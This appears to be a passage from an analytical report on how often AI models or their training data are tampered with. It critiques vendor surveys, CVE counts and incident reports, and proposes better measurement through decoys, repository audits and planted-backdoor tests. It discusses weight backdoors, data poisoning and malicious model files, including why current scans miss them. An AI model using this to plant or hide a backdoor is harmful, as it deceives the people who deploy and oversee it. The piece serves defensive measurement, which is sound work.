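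None of these scans can estimate how many models have a backdoor in their weights. Splunk and Malspark looked at templates and file structure. ModelShield runs the weights, but it monitors the computer for harmful actions and doesn't check whether the model's answers are right. Its made-up input would also be very unlikely to contain a secret trigger. Protect AI's database has a category called "backdoor", but Nguyen and colleagues define it as a hidden change to the model's architecture. A model with Mada's Linux kernel backdoor could pass all these checks, because its file contains no malware and its template is unchanged.

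## What do industry threat reports say about attacks on AI models?

A repository scan can count harmful files, but it can't show how many of the companies using the site have been harmed. Security firms have tried to find out by surveying managers and studying the incidents they investigate. Some of their figures are very high. HiddenLayer, the company that found the fake Privacy Filter, announced in 2024 that 77 per cent of companies had identified breaches of their AI in the previous year. But not every breach involves tampering with a model, and HiddenLayer has described some of its results inconsistently in its publications.

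### HiddenLayer's three surveys

HiddenLayer sells software that protects AI models, and it has published a survey every year since 2024. It surveyed 150 leaders in IT security and data science for the first (HiddenLayer, 2024), 250 IT leaders for the second, and 250 IT and security leaders for the third (HiddenLayer, 2026). The press release for the second survey is dated March 2024, which must be a misprint for 2025, because the results cover breaches during 2024.

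| Survey | Respondents | Result on breaches, in HiddenLayer's words | Result on public repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 150 | 77% "identified breaches to their AI in the past year" | No figure in the press release |
| 2025 | 250 | 74% "report definitely knowing they had an AI breach in 2024" | 45% identified breaches from malware in models from public repositories |
| 2026 | 250 | 31% "do not know whether they experienced an AI security breach" in the past 12 months | 35% cited malware in public model and code repositories |

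The size of the 2026 sample is uncertain. HiddenLayer's *AI Threat Landscape 2026* (2026), the web page for the full report, refers to research from "500+ security professionals". That figure may include people surveyed in an earlier year or people who took part in other research. The percentages in the press release presumably come from the survey of 250 people, since HiddenLayer presents them as results of that survey.

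None of the three press releases defines a breach. In the first, HiddenLayer describes attacks on AI such as stealing a model, getting round a chatbot's restrictions and hiding malware in a model file. A manager who counted any of these as a breach could answer yes, but only the malware would be tampering as defined here.

### Did 74 per cent of companies have a breach?

The full report on the second survey, HiddenLayer's *AI Threat Landscape 2025* (2025), words the main result differently from the press release. It says 74 per cent of IT leaders "definitely know if they had an AI breach in 2024". As worded, that includes leaders who are certain they had no breach. For example, if 20 out of 100 companies found a breach, 54 were sure there had been none, and 26 couldn't tell, then 74 would know if they had had a breach, although only 20 had found one.

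The 2026 result fits this reading. If 31 per cent of organisations didn't know whether they had had a breach, the other 69 per cent presumably did know whether they had had one. HiddenLayer gives 67 per cent as the previous year's equivalent of the 74 per cent, so the three surveys would have produced 67, 74 and 69 per cent, which look like answers to the same question. On this reading, none of the three is the share of companies that had a breach, but we could confirm this only by seeing the wording of the questionnaire.

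HiddenLayer has also published the stronger claim, in a post on its website titled *Top 5 AI Threat Vectors in 2025*. Pearcy (2025) writes there that 74 per cent of IT leaders "definitely experienced an AI breach" and that 98 per cent believe they probably had one. That would leave about five people out of 250 who didn't think a breach was likely. The 98 per cent may have been people who definitely or probably knew whether they had had a breach, and the post may repeat the same confusion between knowing about a breach and having one.

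The 77 per cent who identified a breach in the first survey is also hard to reconcile with HiddenLayer's figure, apparently from the same survey, of 67 per cent who knew whether there had been one. Anyone who has identified a breach knows there was one, so the first figure should not be larger than the second.

The 2025 report may explain this. According to HiddenLayer, 87 per cent of respondents could identify the source of a breach, up from 77 per cent the year before. Only a company that has had a breach can identify its source, so these percentages may cover only breached companies. If the 2024 headline used the same 77 per cent, it may have presented a share of breached companies as a share of all companies, though the matching numbers could be a coincidence. BetaNews repeated the claim in the headline *77 percent of companies have seen breaches in their AI*.

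### What are the 45 and 35 per cent shares of?

The 45 per cent figure in the 2025 survey is the one most closely related to tampering, because malware in a downloaded model is a malicious model file. The press release's wording, "45% identified breaches coming from malware in models pulled from public repositories", could mean 45 per cent of all the companies surveyed. In the full report, however, the number appears under the heading "Identified Breaches", and Pearcy writes that "45% of breaches" involved such malware.

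It seems likely that 45 per cent of the respondents who reported a breach named public repositories as its source. HiddenLayer's own explanation implies that the figure is a share of breaches, but to calculate that exactly, HiddenLayer would have had to ask every respondent how many breaches they had and what caused each one.

Let b be the share of all companies that had an AI breach, and s the share of those companies that blamed malware from a model repository. The share of all companies affected is

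b × s.

With s at 45 per cent, the result is 33 per cent if 74 per cent of companies had a breach, but 9 per cent if 20 per cent did. The survey data aren't enough to narrow this range unless 74 per cent really is the share of companies that had a breach.

HiddenLayer's questions about disclosure allow a rough estimate of b. In the 2025 survey, 45 per cent of organisations had chosen not to report an AI-related breach (a separate result from the earlier 45 per cent). In 2026, 53 per cent admitted withholding a report. Only a company that has discovered a breach can withhold a report of it, so if these are shares of all respondents, about half had discovered a breach at some time, and b would be fairly high. But the shares may again include only companies that had a breach, and the 2026 press release doesn't limit the withheld reports to AI breaches or to the past year.

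It is also unclear whether respondents could name more than one source. In the 2025 survey, 45 per cent named repository malware, 33 per cent chatbots and 21 per cent third-party applications. These add up to 99 per cent, which would fit one answer each, with rounding, but doesn't prove that the sources didn't overlap. The answers about where attacks came from add up to 155 per cent, so respondents must have been able to choose several regions. If each respondent named only one source, almost no one named another cause, such as a dishonest employee or a stolen password.

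The 2026 press release also doesn't explain what the 35 per cent is a share of, and it uses a broader category, "public model and code repositories". Criminals have long put malicious packages on sites for sharing ordinary software, and a company could have downloaded one without downloading a model.

The share fell by ten points even though the category had grown, but this doesn't show that malicious models became rarer. HiddenLayer linked one in eight reported AI breaches in 2026 to agents, which were not among the sources in the 2025 press release. If each respondent chose one source, and the new option took the same proportion of responses from each old one, the share would have fallen from 45 per cent to about 39 per cent without any change in the number of malicious models. The respondents were also different people with somewhat different jobs.

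### Can the surveys and the scans both be right?

A company that uses many models has many chances to encounter a malicious one, even if such models are rare. A figure like 45 per cent can therefore be consistent with scans that found at most 47 malicious models per 100,000. According to Pearcy, 97 per cent of the companies in the 2025 survey used models from public repositories, and only 49 per cent scanned them before deployment. In the 2024 survey, companies had an average of 1,689 AI models in production.

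Suppose a company chose 1,689 models at random from the uploads that Ali and Case checked in the later run of their scanner, ModelShield. At 47 malicious models per 100,000, the chance of choosing at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.00047)¹⁶⁸⁹ ≈ 55 per cent.

However, most of the malicious files in the first run appeared to be researchers' experiments. Ali and Case called about 1.2 files per 100,000 real malware, and at that rate the chance falls to 2 per cent.

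Companies tend to prefer well-known publishers rather than choosing models at random, and they build some models themselves. A few very large users may also account for much of the average. These factors should reduce the risk further, although people can still download an imitation, such as the fake Privacy Filter, believing it is a well-known model.

Either the scans missed most of the malware that companies encounter, or the third of companies that reported a breach caused by a malicious model were counting something broader. They might have counted harmless test files, files that a scanner blocked, or malware from ordinary software packages. The surveys don't separate these possibilities.

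None of the three press releases reports how many companies had found a backdoor in a model. On its 2026 web page, HiddenLayer lists "data poisoning and backdoors" first among five threats and warns that very small amounts of poisoned data can compromise a model's behaviour. This warning agrees with the experiments by Souly and colleagues, but it is about what attackers could do rather than how often they do it.

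### How other surveys put the question

The figure is much lower in IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach* report for 2025, where 13 per cent of 600 organisations reported a breach of an AI model or application and another 8 per cent didn't know whether they had had one. All 600 had suffered a data breach of some kind between March 2024 and February 2025, so the share among companies in general could well be lower.

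IBM's wording still covers more than tampering, because it includes applications. The most common of these incidents came through compromised apps, plug-ins or the interfaces that connect programs. An attacker who steals customer records through a chatbot's plug-in has breached an AI application without changing the model. But the choice of breach rate makes a large difference. If 13 per cent of companies had an AI breach, rather than 74 per cent, and 45 per cent of those blamed repository malware, about 6 per cent of all companies would be affected instead of 33. This calculation combines two surveys of different populations, so it is only an illustration.

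Other surveys use even broader categories. *Internal AI systems emerge as top breach risk* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a survey by the network security company ExtraHop of more than 1,800 security and IT leaders at organisations with over 1,000 employees in seven countries. Of these, 55 per cent considered AI agents, their supporting systems and generative AI applications their biggest attack-surface risk, meaning the part of their technology most open to attack. This figure measures perceived risk rather than actual incidents. Another figure, 85 per cent, combines security incidents with data exposures, which can occur without an attack on a model, as when an employee pastes a confidential contract into a public chatbot.

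ExtraHop's sample is about seven times as large as HiddenLayer's, so its percentages are more precise. The larger sample doesn't provide more information about tampering, because the answers would still combine altered models with many other events.

Before these surveys began, Microsoft researchers interviewed people at 28 organisations about attacks on machine learning for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar and colleagues, 2020). Twenty-five of the organisations said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems, and interviewees most often named data poisoning as the attack that would affect them most. Companies were evidently worried about tampering before the current generation of language models, but a study of their concerns can't show how many had experienced it.

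### The 2,130 AI-related flaws of 2025

*Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a report by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues for the security company Trend Micro, counts recorded software flaws, so its figures don't depend on what managers remember. The researchers searched 330,239 CVE records, the public entries for known software flaws, for AI-related keywords and had a language model check the possible matches. This left 6,086 flaws published between 2018 and 2025, including 2,130 from 2025.

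Most of them have little to do with altered models. The researchers divided them into eight categories:

| Category | Flaws, 2018–2025 | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics processors and AI hardware | 3,127 | Mainly memory errors in Nvidia's drivers and related software |
| Machine-learning frameworks | 1,624 | Libraries such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, including flaws in how they load model files |
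| Language-model tools and applications | 1,243 | Programs for running models or building applications with them |
| AI model security | 876 | Software that runs models for users or checks them |
| AI data pipelines | 755 | Software that collects and prepares data |
| Agentic AI | 363 | Failures of the limits on what agents can do |
| AI supply chain | 114 | Package managers and model registries |
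| MCP servers | 102 | Programs that connect models to outside tools |

One flaw can belong to several categories, so the rows add up to more than 6,086. Just over half of the flaws are in the hardware category, where a typical error lets someone gain extra privileges on a computer. The frameworks category is more relevant because it includes flaws that let a malicious model file run code. A flaw in a data pipeline could help an intruder poison training data. But even in these categories, each entry is a software weakness that an attacker might use, not a case of someone altering a model.

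The types of flaw suggest the same. Only 664 of the 6,086 had a recorded type. The most common, with 62 cases, was cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a web page to run their code in a visitor's browser. Unsafe deserialization, the weakness behind pickle attacks, came third with 38. The tenth most common type had 19 cases. "Embedded Malicious Code", the type given to the altered version of CCleaner, wasn't in the top ten, so it accounted for at most 19 of the 664.

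Girnus and colleagues report that AI-related flaws rose by 34.6 per cent in 2025, while CVE records overall rose by 17.9 per cent. They take this as a sign that attackers are paying more attention to AI systems, and they see the growing number of flaws in language-model applications as evidence that attackers are targeting AI as it comes into everyday use. The count alone doesn't support either conclusion, because companies also released a great deal of new AI software over the same period and security researchers examined it more closely.

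The researchers' own data show this effect, where the yearly total rose from 194 in 2020 to 539 in 2021 after Google systematically audited TensorFlow, its machine-learning library. They call that increase artificial because one company's audit caused it. They argue that the growth in 2025 is different because it occurred across many kinds of software. This is good evidence that one audit didn't cause the rise, but many researchers looking at many products could have.

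The number of flaws with a "critical" severity score fell from 141 in 2024 to 124 in 2025, while the number in the next band down, "high", rose from 343 to 517. The report's other source is Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which rewards researchers who look for flaws and report them. It received 35 reports about AI products, 15 of them about Nvidia's.

As a measure of tampering, the figure of 2,130 is too high because it includes thousands of flaws that could let attackers into software running on the same machines as a model. It is also too low because it probably leaves out nearly all of the malicious uploads found on Hugging Face, most of which didn't need a flaw. The pickle format is designed to let files run commands, and the fake Privacy Filter asked people to run a script. Girnus and colleagues expect between 2,800 and 3,600 AI-related flaws in 2026, but even if they are right, that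 wouldn't show that attackers had altered more models.

### What investigators record

Security companies that respond to incidents can examine the affected computers and often establish what an attacker did. Sophos' *AI Security Report 2026* draws on the company's own casework. One example is a flaw in LiteLLM, a program that lets applications send requests to models from different providers. Attackers exploited the flaw within 36 hours and targeted databases that held customers' access keys for those providers.

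This is stronger evidence than a CVE record alone because it shows that somebody used the flaw. But the attackers wanted the keys, which a thief can use to send requests at the victim's expense without altering the model behind the service. A survey respondent could fairly call the incident an AI breach, which is another reason not to treat a count of such breaches as a count of altered models.

Much of what investigators write about AI concerns criminals who use it as a tool. Sophos thinks the true number of AI-assisted attacks is likely "higher than any vendor can directly evidence", because an attacker's use of AI usually leaves no trace in the victim's records. In one unusual case, the attackers left their development tools on a device that Sophos could examine. Sophos was describing attacks carried out with AI, so its statement is not evidence of how many attacks on models go undetected.

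Verizon's 2025 *Data Breach Investigations Report* has a similar emphasis. It analyses 12,195 confirmed breaches of all kinds, many more than any one company investigates. Its main findings on AI are about criminals using AI to write malicious emails and employees using chatbots on work computers.

Annual totals could miss some malicious model files because of how investigators classify cases. If a company's programmer had run the script in the fake Privacy Filter, responders would have found an infostealer and a list of stolen passwords. They would probably have recorded the case as malware or credential theft, and the totals wouldn't show that it had started with a model repository. To count such cases, investigators would need to record where the malicious file came from as well as what it did. A weight backdoor would be even harder to count, because it can produce insecure code or a wrong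 answer without leaving any malware to find.

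## Can surveys show how often tampering is attempted?

Surveys can capture incidents that investigators never see, because a manager may tell a pollster in confidence what the company has kept quiet. But several steps separate an attacker's attempt from a survey percentage, and each can lose real cases or add false ones.

### From an attempt to a percentage

| Step | How real cases drop out | How false cases get in |
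|---|---|---|
| Somebody attempts to tamper with a model or its data | The target is not a company in the survey | A researcher's test file looks like an attack |
| The attempt succeeds | A filter removes the poisoned data, or the payload fails | A company counts a file that it blocked as a breach |
| The company detects it | Nobody notices, which is likely with a weight backdoor | A scanner raises a false alarm |
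| Staff classify it correctly | They record a malicious model file as password theft | They describe ordinary malware or a chatbot's mistake as tampering |
| The person who answers the survey hears about it | The engineers never tell that manager | The manager remembers a rumour, or an incident from an earlier year |
| That person reports it honestly | They hide something embarrassing | They answer "yes" carelessly |

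The losses multiply. Suppose, with invented figures, that attackers try to tamper with models at 10 per cent of companies and succeed at 30 per cent of those. A fifth of the victims notice, half of those classify the case correctly, 70 per cent of those tell the manager who answers the survey, and 80 per cent of those managers admit it. The survey would then show

10% × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.17%,

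which is about 60 times too low as a measure of attempts. Nobody has measured these shares for tampering, so nobody can correct a real survey for them.

Much of the gap comes from the second step. A survey about breaches excludes failed attempts by design, so even perfectly accurate answers couldn't show how often attackers try.

### How much does the sample size matter?

Sampling error is the difference that arises by chance because a survey reaches some companies and not others. If n companies chosen at random answer a question and a share p says yes, the margin of error at the usual 95 per cent confidence level is about

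1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

In HiddenLayer's 2026 survey of 250 people, 35 per cent blamed malware in public repositories for AI breaches. The margin of error is about 6 percentage points, which gives a range of 29 to 41 per cent. If the 35 per cent is a share of only the respondents who had a breach, and there were 100 of them, the margin grows to about 9 points.

A bigger sample reduces this error, but halving the margin takes four times as many respondents. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) questioned 2,112 businesses for its official survey. According to the technical report on DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), the margin was at most 2.6 percentage points. DSIT had to give some answers more weight than others to match the size, sector and region of British businesses, which made its sample only as precise as a simple random sample of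 1,376.

The formula assumes random selection and accurate answers. It doesn't allow for the losses and additions in the table, which can be much larger than 6 points.

### Who answers, and what they think the question means

Companies that have had an incident may be unusually keen to answer a survey about incidents, or unusually reluctant. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, worked out the effect. When victims are rare, the survey's result is roughly the true rate multiplied by

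(share of victims who respond) / (share of non-victims who respond).

Suppose a pollster contacts 10,000 companies, 100 of which are victims. If half the victims and a tenth of the others reply, the replies come from 50 victims and 990 other companies. Victims then make up 4.8 per cent of the replies but only 1 per cent of the companies contacted. Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley think this kind of bias affected a 2007 survey by the research company Gartner, which found ten times as many phishing victims as estimates that didn't rely on surveys.

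The bias can also lower a survey's figure. DSIT warns that organisations with serious incidents may be less inclined to take part in its survey, although it has no direct evidence that this happens. Without knowing who refused and why, a reader can't tell whether a survey's figure is too high or too low.

Respondents also have to decide what a question means. IO, which sells software for managing security and compliance, commissioned a survey of 3,001 information security workers in the UK and the US. *The state of information security report 2025* (Muncaster, 2025) reports that 26 per cent said their business had experienced "AI data poisoning" in the past 12 months. If the respondents were a random sample, the margin of error would be only 1.6 percentage points.

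The result is still hard to believe. It would make data poisoning more common than ransomware (19 per cent) and nearly as common as phishing (30 per cent). Phishing only requires sending an email, but a data poisoner has to get chosen examples into a model's training data, and the company has to notice before it can report the attack. Unless the questionnaire explained the term, some respondents may have counted errors in a dataset or false statements that a chatbot found on the web.

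Another answer from the same survey is easier to check. Muncaster reports that 71 per cent of respondents said their organisation had been fined in the past year for a data breach or a violation of data protection rules. If the 2,000 British respondents answered like the rest, about 1,400 of them reported such a fine. The UK's data protection regulator publishes its fines, and it usually issues dozens a year at most. Several respondents may have worked for the same organisation, and other bodies can issue fines too, but these factors probably don't explain so large a gap.

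IO (2025) announced the poisoning result without these doubts, under a headline that began "One in Four Organizations Fall Victim to AI Data Poisoning".

### False answers about a rare event

A small share of wrong answers can overwhelm the right ones when the event is rare. Let r be the share of respondents who would truthfully say yes, and e the share of the others who wrongly say yes. The survey shows

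r + e(1 − r).

The following results use assumed values:

| Companies truly affected | Victims who notice | Others who wrongly say yes | Survey result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | All | None | 1% |
| 1% | All | 5% | About 6% |
| 1% | One in ten | None | 0.1% |
| 1% | One in ten | 5% | About 5.1% |
| None | – | 5% | 5% |

In the second row, five out of six "yes" answers are false. In the third row, the survey result is only a tenth of the true rate. The last two rows show the biggest problem with using a survey as evidence of tampering, because their results are almost the same even though one describes real tampering that victims mostly miss and the other describes no tampering.

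A false-answer rate of 5 per cent is realistic for some kinds of survey. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) describes a test by the polling organisation Pew Research Center on 11,114 American adults, who had joined the survey through advertising, email lists and similar routes rather than being selected at random. Ten per cent said they had visited the International Space Station, 9 per cent claimed payments from a government agency that closed in 1920, and 6 per cent said they used a social network that Pew had invented.

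Some people give such answers to finish quickly and collect a reward. According to Mercer, surveys that recruit people offline by random sampling are generally immune to this problem. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* reports that 20 per cent of adults under 30 in an opt-in poll agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to a panel it had recruited at random, 3 per cent agreed.

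These respondents were members of the public, and IT managers may answer more carefully. IT managers may also make different mistakes, such as reporting an incident from outside the period the survey asks about. The 5 per cent in the table is therefore an assumption about companies, though not an extreme one.

The same arithmetic applies to a long dispute over how often Americans use guns in self-defence. *Defensive Gun Uses*, a paper about a national telephone survey, gives earlier estimates ranging from 108,000 to 2.5 million uses a year. The higher number comes from small telephone surveys. It is equivalent to about 1.3 per cent of American adults at the time, or 65 people in a survey of 5,000, so a few dozen false reports could account for most of it. The paper points out that false reports could produce a large overestimate even if nobody who had really used a gun in self-defence reported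 it.

The lower number comes from a government survey of about 100,000 people. According to the National Academies, the survey's interviewers first ask whether someone has been the victim of certain crimes, and ask only victims how they defended themselves. This excludes many mistaken answers, but it can also miss people who don't consider what happened to them one of those crimes. A survey on tampering would have the same tradeoff if it asked about altered models only after a company had reported an "AI breach".

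Kleck and Gertz (1997), whose own survey produced one of the high estimates, complained that their critic David Hemenway had no credible evidence of false reports on that scale. The Harvard Injury Control Research Center's *Gun Threats and Self-Defense Gun Use*, a summary of his work, says that he compared the claim of millions of uses with other evidence and found it invalid. The survey answers alone could not settle the dispute, because nothing in them distinguishes a false "yes" from a true one.

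Florêncio and Herley conclude that if an event is rarer than lying, no survey of any size can measure it accurately. They were writing mainly about financial losses, where one answer can greatly distort an estimate. In a survey of 1,000 people, one person who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion to the estimate for a population of 200 million. Their conclusion about rare events also applies to yes-or-no questions, even though one false answer among 250 adds only 0.4 percentage points to the result. Slides by Florêncio and Herley (2016) compare relying on unverified survey answers to letting a program use unchecked input, the mistake behind SQL injection.

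But careless answers at this rate don't explain the highest figures. If 10 per cent of unaffected respondents wrongly reported data poisoning to IO, the true share would still be about 18 per cent. It would be 1 or 2 per cent only if about a quarter of unaffected respondents answered wrongly. Carelessness is unlikely to produce that many wrong answers, but a vague term could, because many people can misunderstand it in the same way.

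### Does it matter who paid for the survey?

HiddenLayer and IO sell products that look more useful when the threat looks larger. That is a reason to examine their methods, but it doesn't show that their figures are wrong. Florêncio and Herley quote other researchers' warning that those who collect security statistics may have an interest in "under- or over-reporting". A site that hosts models, for example, would benefit from a low number.

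Companies with something to sell also publish inconvenient findings. Vectra AI, a security company, could easily have repeated an alarming percentage, but its page *Data poisoning* reports finding no figure for how often data poisoning occurs in the sources it checked. Those sources include the World Economic Forum's 2026 cybersecurity report and Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, but not IO's survey.

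Whether outsiders can check the work is a better test than who sponsored it. HiddenLayer's report on the fake Privacy Filter described a file and a server that other investigators could examine. The equivalent for a survey would be to publish its exact questions, how it recruited respondents and how many people answered each question. Florêncio and Herley recommend ignoring surveys that don't disclose their methods.

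Governments have interests too, and in the UK a separate body reviews official figures. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Compliance review of statistics from the Cyber Security Breaches Survey* (2026) assesses DSIT's survey against the standards for official statistics. Commercial surveys don't normally go through such a review.

### What surveys can do

Public records almost certainly omit some tampering. In HiddenLayer's 2026 survey, 53 per cent of respondents admitted not reporting a breach because they feared the reaction. This figure has the same weaknesses as the others, but people have little reason to invent such an admission, and if even a small part of it is true, lists of published incidents are incomplete. DSIT promises its respondents confidentiality and anonymity, which may persuade companies to describe incidents they would not announce publicly.

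Surveys are more reliable about things that are common and that respondents know first-hand. Suppose 60 per cent of companies scan the models they download, and 5 per cent of those that scan and 5 per cent of those that don't answer wrongly. The survey would show 59 per cent, which is close enough for most purposes. With the same error rates, an incident that affected 1 per cent of companies would appear to affect 5.9 per cent.

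Spending and responsibilities are good subjects for a survey because a manager can answer questions about them from a budget or from daily experience, without having to detect a hidden attack. HiddenLayer reports that 91 per cent of organisations added AI security to their budgets for 2025, but more than 40 per cent gave it less than a tenth of the budget. It also reports that 73 per cent had internal disagreements over who was responsible for AI security. The answers may still be too flattering, as DSIT warns about its own survey, so the share of companies that say they scan their models is probably higher than the share that do.

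Surveys can also measure uncertainty. In HiddenLayer's survey, 31 per cent of respondents didn't know whether they had had an AI breach, which is useful information about how well companies monitor their systems. But "don't know" means only that respondents couldn't tell, so it shouldn't be read as a yes. Muncaster makes this mistake with an IBM finding that 11 per cent of companies with a data breach weren't sure whether it had involved staff using AI without permission, writing that this "means that they probably did".

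Errors can make a survey's reported level wrong, and when events are rare they also hide most trends between repeated surveys, even if the error rate stays the same. If the share of affected companies doubled from 1 to 2 per cent and 5 per cent of the rest wrongly said yes each time, the result would rise from about 6 to 6.9 per cent. Two surveys with DSIT's sample size could easily differ by that much through chance.

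### How a better survey would work

DSIT's survey is a good example to follow, although it doesn't list tampering with AI models as a separate crime. DSIT selects businesses at random, contacts them mainly by telephone and publishes its questionnaire. Its questions on cybercrime exclude attacks that software stopped. When one attack leads to another, DSIT counts only the main crime to avoid counting one incident several times. It also rejects comparisons that its methods can't support, such as those with government surveys from 2012 to 2015 in which companies chose for themselves whether to take part.

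A survey of tampering would need a definition that respondents could apply without specialist knowledge. It might ask whether anyone at the company had found a model, model file or training dataset altered without permission. Further questions could establish which part had changed, whether anyone had used it and what evidence the company had. Blocked attempts should have their own answer option, since DSIT's rule would exclude them. The survey could also include an invented type of attack, as Pew did with a made-up social network. The share of respondents who reported that attack would estimate e, the rate of false answers.

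A survey could take its terms from ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the US research organisation MITRE. According to Vectra AI, the July 2026 version labels techniques "Feasible", "Demonstrated" or "Realized". Training data poisoning and the publication of poisoned models are labelled realized, while poisoning a model itself is a separate entry labelled only demonstrated. The labels help distinguish possible attacks from actual ones, but they don't show how often anyone has used a technique.

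Even if every company answered accurately, a survey would need many respondents. If one company in a thousand had found an altered model, a sample of 2,112 companies would include about two of them. A pollster would need around 15,000 companies to measure that rate to within half its value.

### Counting attempts without asking managers

Companies could instead report incidents to a central body and attach evidence, such as the altered file, its hash or a log of what it did. Specialists could then discard false alarms and recognise when several companies had found the same file. In HiddenLayer's survey, 85 per cent of respondents supported mandatory disclosure, although the number who had withheld reports suggests that a reporting system would also have to protect companies from publicity. The system would still miss incidents that companies failed to detect. Its organisers would need to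 know how many companies were required to report to turn the count into a rate.

Decoys can record attempts that would otherwise leave no trace. A research group could publish small datasets open to public contributions, keep exact copies of the originals and inspect every later change. The decoy server that attracted an attempt to misuse a chat template worked in a similar way. If 1,000 decoy datasets ran for a year and none attracted a poisoning attempt, the group could say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 0.3 per cent of such datasets attract one in a year. The result might not apply to the datasets that large developers use, which are far more attractive targets. An attacker might also recognise a decoy.

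Auditors could also examine models directly. Every few months, they would draw a fresh random sample from everything on a repository, apply the same definition each time, and check every alarm by hand. Unlike the past scans, these repeated audits could show a trend. If the auditors gave models with more downloads a greater chance of selection, the results would describe what people download rather than what has been uploaded.

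A random sample would have to be very large to measure how often model files contain malware. At ModelShield's rate of about 1.2 cases of real malware per 100,000 models, auditors would need to sample about 250,000 models to expect to find three cases. It would be more practical to scan every file automatically and keep the random sample for slower tests of the weights.

The number of backdoors found by those slower tests would depend on how many they missed. Auditors could estimate the share missed by having a separate team add models with known backdoors to the sample. If the tests found 30 of 50 planted models, their detection rate would be 60 per cent. Three confirmed backdoors among 10,000 ordinary models would then suggest a true number of about five, though with so few cases the margin of error would be wide. The correction would work only for backdoors that resembled the planted ones,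 and the team could plant only the kinds that researchers already know how to make.
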